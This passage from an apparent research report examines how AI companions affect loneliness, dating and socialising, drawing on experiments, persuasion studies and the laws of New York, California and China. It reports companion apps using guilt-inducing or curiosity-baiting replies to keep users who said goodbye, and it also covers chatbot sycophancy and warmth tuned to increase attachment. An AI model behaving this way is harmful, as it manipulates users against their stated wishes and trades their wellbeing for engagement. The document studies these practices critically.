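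There are good reasons to doubt the size of these effects. The method relies on predicting local app use from use in nearby counties and those counties' other characteristics, but the prediction was weak, scoring between 2 and 3 on a test where economists usually want at least 10. Without this method, there was no significant relationship between app use and marriage. If the estimates held for large changes, doubling app use would cut marriages by about a quarter and gonorrhoea by more than 40%, which is hard to believe.

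Their theory is more useful than their numbers. In their model, people view profiles one at a time and decide whether to pursue each person or keep looking. Easier searching makes each person better off but also choosier, so a smaller share of encounters lead to couples. A larger pool of people offers more choice but also more rivals. An app that every user is glad to have could therefore reduce the number of couples. Users of LGBTQ+ apps, who often had few ways to meet partners before, were one of the few groups for whom more app use led to more marriages.

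Other studies disagree about marriage. *The Rise of Online Dating and Heterogamous Marriages* (Hwang, de Paula and Yang, 2026) reports that Jung and Lusher found Tinder had no effect on the overall marriage rate but increased divorce and separation. An earlier study by Bellou found that home broadband raised marriage rates among young Americans between 2000 and 2005. In their own analysis of 11 dating platforms, Hwang and colleagues found that Tinder's popularity in a state was associated with fewer same-race marriages, while the popularity of Match.com and Zoosk was associated with more. If products that all introduce people to each other can have opposite effects, there is little reason to expect all AI companions to have the same effect.

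### Whether phones caused the fall in couples

Marriage has become much less common among young Americans. *Disengaged* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) reports that among people aged 21 to 30 who had no degree and weren't studying, the share who were married fell from 31.7% to 21.1% for men and from 41.4% to 30.0% for women between 2005–07 and 2015–19. This matters for loneliness because, as Fischer found, a partner affects how lonely people feel much more than friends do.

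Hudson and Moscoso Boedo argue that phones are partly responsible for the decline in marriage. Fast 4G mobile internet reached different parts of the country in different years, so within each area they compared people just young enough to have grown up with it with people slightly too old. The younger group married less, and the drop began with the first people to come of age with 4G. It appeared among women with and without degrees, but not among men with degrees.

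Diaries kept by single young men without degrees suggest how this could happen. Between 2003–07 and 2015–19, these men began spending 34 more minutes a day on screen leisure alone and 20 fewer minutes with friends, while their working hours stayed the same. Men who spend less time with friends have fewer chances to meet a friend's sister or colleague. But the diaries can't show whether the men saw friends less because of screens or turned to screens because they were already alone.

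The timing is a problem for the theory, because the married share of these men fell by about 1.7 percentage points a year before 2007 and only 0.6 points a year afterwards. Phones could still have contributed if the decline would otherwise have slowed even more, but they can't have started it. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo acknowledge this and present the 4G comparison as supporting evidence, not as a measure of how many marriages phones prevented.

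Follett (2026), in *What If Smartphones Aren't Killing Romance — but Saving It?*, takes the opposite view. She notes that teenage dating began to decline in the early 1990s and that more than half of new American couples in 2021 met online. She concludes that couple formation would probably suffer if dating apps disappeared. That may be true if they vanished tomorrow, but the number of couples who met online doesn't show how many extra couples the apps created. A couple who matched on Hinge might otherwise have met at a friend's party, so the diversion ratio matters here too.

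Follett also cites research finding that online dating made people hardly any pickier between 2008 and 2021. That counts against the idea that apps reduce marriage by encouraging people to hold out for someone better. Phones probably had some effect on couple formation, but the evidence doesn't show how large, and most of the long decline must have other causes.

### A smaller pool of people to meet

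AI companions could have the opposite spillovers to dating apps. A dating app's main attraction is its other users, so each person who joins gives someone else another profile to see. If a single man is satisfied with an AI girlfriend and stops looking, other users have one fewer. In Ershov and colleagues' model, people can give up searching when it no longer seems worth the effort, and a good AI partner would make giving up more attractive.

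The effect on people who are still dating depends on who stops. Suppose a town has 100 single men and 100 single women who would all eventually pair up, but 20 of the men choose AI partners instead. Twenty women who never used AI are then left without a partner, while the remaining men have more choice. If 20 women also leave, everyone who remains can still find someone. So far, the use of romantic AI seems fairly balanced between men and women. In a survey reported in *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026), men were only slightly more likely to use it.

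The effect also depends on the size of the dating pool. In a large city, losing a few per cent of single people from the pool would hardly be noticeable, and in Ershov and colleagues' model a slightly smaller pool even makes each remaining person more likely to find a match. In a village, or among gay men in a small town, losing a few people could leave hardly anyone to meet.

AI companions can also spread without recruiting groups of people, because a companion works just as well when nobody else nearby uses one. Tinder was useless until other people nearby had joined, so the company recruited whole clubs at a time. The effects of AI companions may therefore be scattered across many communities, which would make them harder to detect than Tinder's effects on campuses.

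Some uses of AI make the dating pool larger or easier to search. In a survey of about 1,000 single Americans aged 18 to 39, roughly 64% said AI helped them with tasks such as improving a dating profile or starting a conversation, according to Axios' *Match Group says singles want AI help* (2026). When a shy woman sends a first message because ChatGPT helped her write it, AI has increased human contact.

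### Whether users of romantic AI date less

No published study appears to have measured whether single people go on fewer dates after they start using a romantic AI.

The closest evidence comes from interviews in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* with young adults who had AI partners. They said the relationship had left them less interested in romance with people, and some compared it to a drug they couldn't give up. They also said it had taught them social skills and given them the confidence to wait for someone who would treat them well. Waiting could protect a woman from a bad boyfriend or keep her single for years, and the study was too small and too short to show which is more common.

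Willoughby and colleagues surveyed young adults who were dating, engaged or married. They found that 15% regularly used a chatbot that simulated a committed romantic partner, and that these people's real relationships were less stable. Half of the users wished their partner would behave more like the AI, and 69% thought it important to keep the full extent of their use from their partner.

In a heading, the report claims that AI partners "decrease the stability of real-life relationships", but it then acknowledges that the cause may run the other way, with people in poor relationships turning to AI. The survey also left out single people, so it can't show whether they date less. The organisations behind the survey, the Wheatley Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, both exist partly to promote marriage and family life. That may explain why the heading goes further than the evidence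 supports, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

Estimates of how many people use romantic AI vary widely. Willoughby and colleagues cite a Gallup survey in which 10% of people aged 18 to 28 had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month. Gizmodo's *Is Everyone Really Dating AI Chatbots?* cites a survey of 2,000 adults under 40 in which only 1% said they had an AI companion. Someone who occasionally flirts with a chatbot might be counted in the first survey but not in the second, because he doesn't consider it a companion.

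Using romantic AI could also reduce dating among people who still want to date, because others may reject them for it. In the survey of singles, two in five said they would refuse to date someone who used an AI companion app, as did 51% of women aged 18 to 24. Match Group, which published the survey, owns Tinder and Hinge, so it has an obvious interest in the conclusion of its *AI Is Everywhere Romance Is Still Off Limits* that nothing can replace human connection in love. People may also act differently from how they answered, especially if users hide the habit as often as Willoughby and colleagues found.

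Worldwide, people spent more than twice as much time on companion apps in the first half of 2026, while use of dating apps fell, according to figures from the research company Sensor Tower reported by DatingNews. This doesn't show that people are swapping one for the other. In Ershov and colleagues' data, the use of mobile dating apps peaked in 2019, three years before Character.AI and ChatGPT appeared. Many people had already lost interest in dating apps by then, though companions may have added to the decline since.

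### How much companions could reduce socialising

A simple calculation gives a sense of how much AI companions could reduce social participation across a country:

fall in average socialising = share of people using companions × their daily minutes × diversion ratio

If 20% of people use an AI companion for 30 minutes a day, and 30% of that time would otherwise have gone to socialising, average socialising time across the population falls by 0.2 × 30 × 0.3 = 1.8 minutes a day. Americans' average socialising time has fallen by about ten minutes a day in two decades, so this would be a little under a fifth of that fall.

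The inputs below are illustrative. Surveys give some guidance on the share of people, but the daily minutes and the diversion ratios are assumptions.

| Example | Share of people | Minutes a day | Diversion ratio | Fall in average socialising, in minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very few users | 1% | 30 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Use specifically for company, roughly as now | 5% | 30 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Central example | 20% | 30 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
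| Broad definition of social use | 27% | 30 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Twice the diversion | 20% | 30 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Three times the use | 20% | 90 | 0.3 | 5.4 |
| Companions increase contact | 20% | 30 | −0.1 | −0.6 (a rise) |

The 1% comes from the survey that Gizmodo cites, and the 27% is a figure for American internet users from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026). The 27% includes people who had used AI only for amusement, so 30 minutes a day is probably too high for many of them. The diversion ratio of 0.6 comes from the diaries of young single men, who spent 20 fewer minutes with friends and 34 more alone with screens. It assumes that screens caused the entire loss of time with friends, and it is probably too high for most people.

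Companions would have to become far more popular to cause, on their own, a fall in socialising as large as that of the past two decades. If each minute with a companion displaced 0.3 minutes of socialising, a third of all people would need to spend 100 minutes a day with one. The possible fall is also limited by how much users already socialise. Americans socialise for an average of 35 minutes a day, so if 20% of people had socialised as much as everyone else and then gave it up completely for companions, the average would fall by seven minutes.

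In the central example, each user loses nine minutes of socialising a day, or 55 hours a year, which is about a quarter of the average American's socialising. The national average loss is much smaller because it includes four people who don't use companions for every one who does.

Multiplying averages can also mislead, because the heaviest users may have unusually high or low diversion ratios. Suppose half the users spend ten minutes a day with a companion and half spend 50, which still averages 30, and the average ratio is 0.3. If the light users' ratio is 0.1 and the heavy users' is 0.5, the national fall is 2.6 minutes instead of 1.8. If the ratios are reversed, perhaps because the heavy users are isolated people with little contact to lose, the fall is only one minute.

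#### What spillovers would add

The calculation counts only the users' own lost time, not that of the people they would have seen. If all the lost contact were one-to-one and nobody replaced it, those people's lost time would add another 1.8 minutes in the central example, for a total of 3.6. If friends and relatives replaced half of their lost time by seeing other people, the total would be 2.7 minutes.

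The spillover is less predictable when people meet in larger groups. If one of five friends skips dinner, the other four can still meet, so the spillover may be close to zero. But if that friend is the one who always books the table, the dinner may not happen at all.

People whose invitations keep getting turned down may also become discouraged and stop sending them, even to friends who would have accepted. If each minute of lost contact led to another half minute, which led to another quarter, and so on, the total loss would double from 3.6 minutes to 7.2, equal to most of the fall over the past two decades. Nobody has measured this effect for AI companions, so the 7.2 minutes is only an illustration of how much it could matter.

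Minutes of socialising are also a poor measure of the effect on whether people form couples. If two people never meet because one of them has stopped looking for a partner, both could lose decades of shared breakfasts and evenings watching television. Time diaries don't count these as socialising, so the national figure might hardly change even if both people were much lonelier.

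## What more capable and more persuasive models would change

The estimates of lost socialising assume that companions stay roughly as they are now. Better models could change how long people use them, how much relief each hour brings, and how much of that time would otherwise have gone to other people. Most experiments are a limited guide because newer models have surpassed the ones they used. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues ran their sycophantic chatbot on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024.

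A companion that understands people better should relieve more loneliness, but it should also be a more tempting substitute for a friend. In the earlier example, an hour with an AI brings one unit of relief and an hour with people brings five. If a tenth of the AI time would otherwise have gone to people (a diversion ratio of 0.1), each AI hour leaves the user half a unit better off. If a new model doubles the relief to two units and the ratio stays at 0.1, the net gain triples to one and a half units. If the ratio rises to 0.3, the gain is only half a unit, the same as before, but each AI hour displaces three times as much time with people. If it rises to 0.5, each AI hour leaves the user half a unit lonelier.

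More hours of use would amplify a companion's effect, whether it relieves loneliness or deepens it. A model that is better company therefore won't necessarily make its users less lonely.

### Chatbots tuned to seek a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested one way of making a chatbot better company. They identified a pattern of internal activity in Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, linked to friend-like behavior such as joking, expressing feelings and showing interest in the user. They added or subtracted different amounts of this pattern to make five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to very warm.

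They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to use one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or politics, and whether the chatbot had access to earlier conversations. The table compares people assigned to the warmer versions with those assigned to the colder ones.

| Outcome | Difference with warmer versions |
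|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI company in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD |
| Social health | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

Warmth made people more attached without making them measurably better off. People rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth, partly because they had come to like the colder versions more. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and faster with the warmer versions.

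Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern also seen in addiction. They classified 23% of participants as wanting their chatbot more over the month while liking it less. They estimate that one extra person develops this pattern for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also emotional.

The comparison with addiction seems premature. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people are often a little sad when something ends. The warmer and colder versions didn't differ significantly overall in whether people took extra time to say goodbye at the end of the study, which was the only behavioural measure. The increase in people's intention to seek AI company is better evidence that a warm chatbot makes people want more of that company.

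The social health score combined loneliness with how connected people were to family and friends. The plausible range for warmth's effect on this score, −0.02 to 0.10 SD, makes a large effect over a month unlikely. But the researchers fixed the conversations at ten minutes a day, so the experiment can't show whether people would spend more time with a warmer chatbot.

Attachment peaked at a moderate dose of warmth (0.5), and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that friend-like behaviour had risen by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.3. If the trend has continued, many ordinary assistants may now be close to the level that made people most attached.

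### Appeals when users say goodbye

Companies can also increase use by making an app harder to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps responded when a user said goodbye. The researchers held 200 short conversations on each app, ended each with a line such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply.

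Some replies to the user's goodbye tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, and others hinted at something the user would miss. In a few, the character grabbed the user by the arm. These emotional appeals made up 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a well-being app, produced none. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and the average for all six apps is 31%. The abstract refers to "real farewells", although GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the conversations.

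The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people talking. They had 1,161 Americans chat with a companion for 15 minutes and send a farewell. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. On average, people who got a polite goodbye stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four appeals kept people for 42 to 63 seconds.

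Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after the pushier appeals. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that three-quarters of the users had repeated that they wanted to go.

In a further experiment, people who read the clingy or coercive replies were much more likely to say they would stop using the app. The "one more thing" message did not have this effect, even though it kept people longest. A company that watched its own figures could easily settle on the tactic that users object to least.

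The direct effect on time is probably small. People said goodbye in 12% to 23% of the conversations the researchers checked on other chatbots. Even if 23% of conversations ended in a goodbye, 37% of goodbyes met with an appeal, and each appeal added 82 seconds, the average conversation would last only seven seconds longer. Heavy users could lose more, because goodbyes were much more common in long conversations. Outside an experiment, somebody who goes back to ask what the "one more thing" was might stay for half an hour.

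### What companies earn from time

The goodbye study can't show whether anyone designed these replies. A model trained on a lot of romantic fiction may produce clingy lines without being instructed to. But a company has little financial reason to remove them if they keep people in the app.

An app funded by advertising earns more the longer people use it, because it can show them more adverts. An app with a flat monthly subscription doesn't, and a subscriber who chats for hours costs more to serve, but people are more likely to renew something they use every day. Either way, the company loses a customer when a user makes enough friends to stop needing the app.

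How the six apps make money doesn't neatly predict how often they use emotional appeals. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried adverts when De Freitas and colleagues tested them, yet Chai had the lowest rate among the five apps that made such appeals. Flourish, which made none, sold no premium extras and is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider more than profit. It was the only such company in the sample, so the absence of emotional appeals may come from its purpose, its finances or its designers.

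Ordinary training can push models in the same direction even when a company isn't trying to keep people hooked. Companies often train models on people's ratings of short conversations. Kirk and colleagues found that a warm chatbot's advantage is greatest at first, so ratings from a first conversation will overstate how much people like it a month later.

Users also tend to choose flattery when they can. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, then pick one to continue with. Most (54.6%) picked the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

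Making a model less flattering isn't especially hard. According to Stanford University (2026), the computer scientist Myra Cheng and her colleagues found that a model became more critical when they told it to start its answer with "wait a minute". Cheng worries that AI makes it easy to avoid friction with other people, when some friction is good for a relationship. But a company that removes flattery from its model may lose users to one that keeps it.

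### How persuasion grows with size and training

A model could also affect human contact by changing people's minds about how to spend their time. The best research on AI persuasion concerns politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with almost 77,000 British adults, in which 19 models argued for positions on 707 issues. Conversations with the leading models moved opinions by roughly 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. The table shows how much each change added.

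| Change | Extra effect on opinions, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | +3.5 |
| Picking the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most (open models) | +2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | +0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | +0.4 |

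How a company trains and instructs a model affects its persuasiveness more than the model's size does. Among commercial models, which companies train in different ways, size was not reliably linked to persuasiveness. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Persuasiveness also varies among models of the same generation. Of the four companies' models compared in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 changed opinions the most and Grok 4 the least.

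AI already persuades better than experts in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared it with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. Its advantage seems to come from the amount of text it produces. It wrote 294 words per message to the debaters' 54, and replied almost at once. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

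Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The paper suggests that how often people talk to AI may matter more than how persuasive each conversation is. That would be important for companions, because a user may talk to one every evening, whereas a campaign may get only one conversation with a voter.

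### From opinions to habits

How much AI changes people's opinions is a poor guide to how much it changes their behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. It raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most people to sign. Presenting many facts was the best strategy for changing opinions and the worst of eight for getting signatures.

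Opinions also changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while signing rose mostly among those who already had. So a model may be able to get people to do what they're already inclined to do without being good at talking them into anything new.

The closest evidence on personal life comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), in which British adults discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% said they had followed its advice, as did more than 60% of those given high-stakes advice. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the overall figure from 73.6% to 77.7%.

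Those figures overstate the model's influence. In a comparison group that talked about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, and some people in both groups would have done the same without it. People who got personal advice had no better well-being at the follow-up than those who had talked about hobbies. The trial didn't measure whether anyone saw more of their friends, and following relationship advice can mean ending a relationship.

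Seeing friends takes much longer than signing a petition, has to happen repeatedly, and depends on other people being free. Results on political persuasion therefore probably exaggerate how easily AI could change social habits in a few conversations. They may also understate the risk of displacement, because a companion could replace time with friends just by being good company in the evening, without ever arguing against seeing them.

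### Memory, voice and agents that start conversations

Memory has so far done surprisingly little to make companions more appealing, even though it saves users from having to explain themselves again. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' experiment clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 when it had none. Memory made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend, by three points, but it didn't affect how engaging participants found the chatbot or their emotional and social health.

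Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier sessions, another drew on a long questionnaire about the user, and a third had no information about the user. People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, at a similar rate with all three versions. But their disclosure of personal details increased faster with the version that remembered earlier sessions.

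People whose chatbot had a memory, or knew nothing about them, said they were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice at the end of the study than at the start. Those whose chatbot used the questionnaire reported no such fall. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that uses a file of answers feels more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a person. That's possible, but the difference between the questionnaire group and the group whose chatbot knew nothing was significant only for experts, though it narrowly missed significance for friends. Since everyone used a chatbot, the study also can't show that AI caused the fall.

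Studies lasting five days or four weeks may be too short to show how a companion's memory affects users. After three years of conversations, a companion can draw on what the user has said about a divorce, a difficult manager and a sister's illness. A new acquaintance knows none of this, and the effort of explaining it might put the user off getting to know them. Memory can also backfire when it's wrong. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that charity appeals tailored to the wrong person raised less than generic ones.

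Voice made no significant difference to loneliness or contact with people in Fang and colleagues' experiment, although Li and colleagues list it with names, avatars and memory among the features that researchers expect to make software feel more social.

Agents that start conversations could matter more. Until recently, a companion could take up a user's time only after the user opened an app. Agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, both from 2026, can start the conversation themselves. This affects the diversion ratio because the ratio depends on timing. A man who opens an app at midnight has usually run out of people to call, but a message at six o'clock arrives while he is still deciding what to do with his evening. The participants in Kirk's and Akbulut's experiments talked to their chatbots on a set routine, so the results don't cover software that chooses when to start a conversation.

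A well-timed message could equally remind him that it's his brother's birthday.

### Persuading people to see each other

Any improvement in a model that makes a companion better at keeping users talking could also make it better at helping them spend time with other people. Suppose a nurse who has just moved to a new city tells her companion on a Friday that she is lonely. It could keep her talking for two hours, or it could ask which colleagues she gets on with, help her text one of them and suggest a café near the hospital.

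The petition experiments are encouraging here because AI was best at getting people to act on views they already held, and most lonely people presumably already think they would enjoy company. One of the most effective strategies was to have people plan when and how they would act, which raised signing by 21.2 points. A lonely person could make the same kind of plan, such as ringing their sister on Sunday after lunch.

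AI can also get people to do something for others at a small cost to themselves. In Hackenburg and colleagues' last experiment, it competed with professional fundraisers to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and the fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Persuading someone to call their sister might have a longer-lasting effect, because if she enjoys the call, she may ring back the next week without any prompting from software.

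In the central example for a whole country, each user loses nine minutes of socialising a day, or about an hour a week. To offset that loss, a companion would need to persuade each user to spend one extra hour a week with a friend. If a weekly suggestion worked as well as the petition conversations and raised the chance of such a meeting by 20 percentage points, it would add one meeting every five weeks and recover about a fifth of the loss. Each meeting would also give the friend an hour of company. Daily suggestions might recover more, unless people learned to ignore them.

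Some evidence suggests that people would accept a companion like this. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' experiment grew to like the colder chatbots over the month and found them as helpful as the warm ones. Flourish lets people say goodbye without pressing them to stay. Luettgau and colleagues' trial suggests that many people would at least say they had taken the advice.

Encouragement to socialize won't suit everyone. A woman who can't manage the stairs can't use a suggestion to join a walking group, but an agent could help her a lot by arranging a weekly phone call or visit. A man with a controlling partner may need to spend fewer evenings at home. People who opened an app for comfort may resent a lecture about their social life and switch to an app that doesn't give one.

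The biggest obstacle is that companies can't easily measure human contact. One of the methods in the persuasion experiments generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would change the user's mind most. A companion company could use the same method to pick the reply most likely to get the user to phone a friend, or the one most likely to keep the user typing. An app automatically records typing, but not whether the user phoned a friend. To train for human contact, a company would have to ask users about it, as Zhao and colleagues did in their daily questionnaires, or get permission to look at their calendars. It would then have to release the model that most increased human contact, even if people spent less time using it.

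## What loneliness policy does about AI companions

Companies have little reason to train AI companions to encourage human contact if doing so reduces the time users spend in the app. Governments could give them a reason, and several had loneliness policies before ChatGPT existed. Officials designed those policies for people with too few visitors and nowhere to go, and have only recently had to decide whether talking to an AI companion counts as social contact.

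### How loneliness became a matter for governments

Britain appointed the world's first minister for loneliness in January 2018, on the advice of a commission that continued the work of Jo Cox, a murdered MP. The government's strategy, published that October, promoted social prescribing, in which a doctor refers a lonely patient to a link worker, who helps them find a choir, a walking group or a lunch club. The government also gave grants to community groups and adopted standard survey questions on loneliness.

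Japan appointed a minister for loneliness in February 2021, after suicides rose in the first year of the pandemic. A law in force since April 2024 makes national and local government responsible for addressing loneliness and isolation, and charities do much of the work by running helplines and places to meet.

In May 2023 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, issued an advisory, *Our Epidemic of Loneliness and Isolation*, that compared the risk of early death from lacking social connection to that from smoking up to 15 cigarettes a day. An advisory is a public warning and provides no funding. Two years later the World Health Organization's Commission on Social Connection estimated that one person in six is lonely and that loneliness contributes to about 871,000 deaths a year. The death estimate is based on correlations, and illness can also make people lonely.

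Loneliness affects one person in six. That is enough to justify government action even if the disputed claim that loneliness is rising turns out to be false.

### Which measures work

*A Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Reduce Loneliness* (Masi, Chen and colleagues, 2011) pooled 50 studies of programmes for lonely people. In the 20 that randomly assigned participants, loneliness fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, or two points on the UCLA scale. Effects were roughly twice as large in studies with weaker designs, so the comparison group matters when judging an agency's claim of success.

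The most effective programmes tried to change how lonely people interpret others. A man whose text goes unanswered may decide that his friend is avoiding him and not write again. A therapist can help him consider that the friend might be busy. Such programmes lowered loneliness by about 0.6 standard deviations, though only four randomised trials had tested them. Giving people more chances to meet did little to lower their loneliness scores.

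This weakens the case for lunch clubs, although they still reduce isolation if their members would otherwise have eaten alone. It also weakens the case for sycophantic companions, because a chatbot that agrees that a user's friend sounds inconsiderate is doing roughly the opposite of what the best programmes do.

Programmes that offer human company also need people to run them. A British trial of telephone friendship groups for people aged 75 and over stopped early because the charity couldn't find and keep enough volunteers. An official with a long waiting list and no volunteers might reasonably try an AI companion.

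### Public bodies that hand out companions

In 2022, New York State's Office for the Aging began giving ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, to several hundred older people. ElliQ starts conversations, suggests activities and can place calls to relatives.

In 2023 the office announced that ElliQ had reduced loneliness by 95%. That figure is probably the share of users who said the robot helped. It can't be a fall in scores on the full UCLA scale, because even a drop from the highest score to the lowest is only 75%. The office published no comparison with similar people who had no robot, and people who keep a free robot and answer questions about it tend to be the ones who like it.

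In South Korea, local governments have given thousands of older people who live alone a soft doll called Hyodol, which chats, reminds them to take their medicine and can alert care staff if it detects no movement nearby. Korean evaluations have reported less depression among users, but mostly by comparing their scores before and after they received the doll. If an alert leads a social worker to visit, some of the benefit comes from the visit, so a fair comparison group would need the same visits without the doll.

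Both governments could learn more about the robots' effect on loneliness at little cost. An agency with more applicants than robots could allocate the first batch by lottery, then compare the people who received one with those still waiting. The few randomised trials with older people are too small to measure the effect reliably.

### Laws that restrict companions

New York also regulates companions, under a law that took effect a little over three years after the ElliQ programme began. California's law and China's rules took effect in 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the duties in the Chinese rules article by article, and City-Yuwa, a Tokyo law firm, has published a Japanese translation of them (2026).

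| | New York | California (SB 243) | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 15 July 2026 |
| Disclosure | Notice that the companion isn't human, at the start and every three hours | Notice if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human | Notice that it is AI, repeated if a user seems dependent |
| Self-harm | Protocol for detecting it and referring users to crisis services | Similar protocol, which the company must publish | Company must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
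| Minors | No separate rules | Reminder to take a break every three hours; safeguards against sexual content | No virtual partners or relatives; parental consent under 14 |
| Long sessions, adults | Only the notice above | None | Reminder every two hours |
| Contact with other people | None | None | Services may not aim to replace it or damage users' relationships |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Suspension, and fines up to about $30,000 |

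The American laws deal mainly with deception, suicide and children, which is understandable because they followed lawsuits over teenagers who had died or harmed themselves. But a company could fully comply with both laws while its adult users stopped seeing anyone. An earlier version of SB 243 came closer to addressing isolation. It would have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards that keep users coming back, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

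From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but not how long people spend with AI companions.

### China's attempt to protect relationships

Chinese officials gave social withdrawal as a reason for their rules on AI companions. *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, warns of young users retreating from real relationships. It cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 20% said they wanted to talk only to AI. That is alarming, but many teenagers sometimes don't want to talk to people, and the survey doesn't show how many acted on it.

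Two articles directly address isolation. Article 10 forbids companies from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact. Article 8 forbids pandering to users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer.

Both will be hard to enforce. Companies won't put in writing that they want users to drop their friends, and showing that a chatbot damaged a friendship means knowing what the friendship was like before. China's safety assessments won't supply that evidence. A company must file one when it launches a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers user numbers, hours of use, ages, crisis handling and complaints, but it doesn't have to cover whether users see other people.

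The two-hour reminder is easier to check but probably weaker. It applies only to continuous use. Character.AI's 12 million current users average 120 minutes a day, according to the North Carolina attorney general's account in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). Someone who spread those two hours over four half-hour sessions would never see a reminder. There also appears to be no trial of whether these reminders lead people to meet friends in person.

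Article 19 fits the existing research best. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. The rule would outlaw the "before you go" replies that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. It would spare people some irritation but probably save them little time.

The same rules also promote companions. Article 6 encourages companies to extend them, in an orderly way, to childcare, company for older people and support for particular groups. Article 15 calls for clear warnings and prompt help when older people use them. A company whose companion talks to a widower every evening could therefore be doing what Article 6 encourages, but still break Article 10 if an inspector decided that the companion was meant to replace his contact with neighbours.

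#### What the companies did

Several large companies withdrew features before the rules took effect. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reports that Tencent removed user-made characters from its Yuanbao assistant in June, and that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen followed in July. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) notes that people had also used the characters for language practice and writing. The law didn't ban these features, and its fines are trivial for companies of this size, but it also allows a service to be suspended, which is a more serious penalty. Removing a sideline may have been cheaper than assessing it.

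Doubao attributed the shutdown to product adjustments. An industry observer quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) thought that both compliance and weak commercial prospects had played a part.

Doubao gave users until 15 October to view and export their chats before deleting them, while Qwen's users lost access to their earlier conversations. One woman cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). Others described an "emotional void" to Sixth Tone (*China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, 2026).

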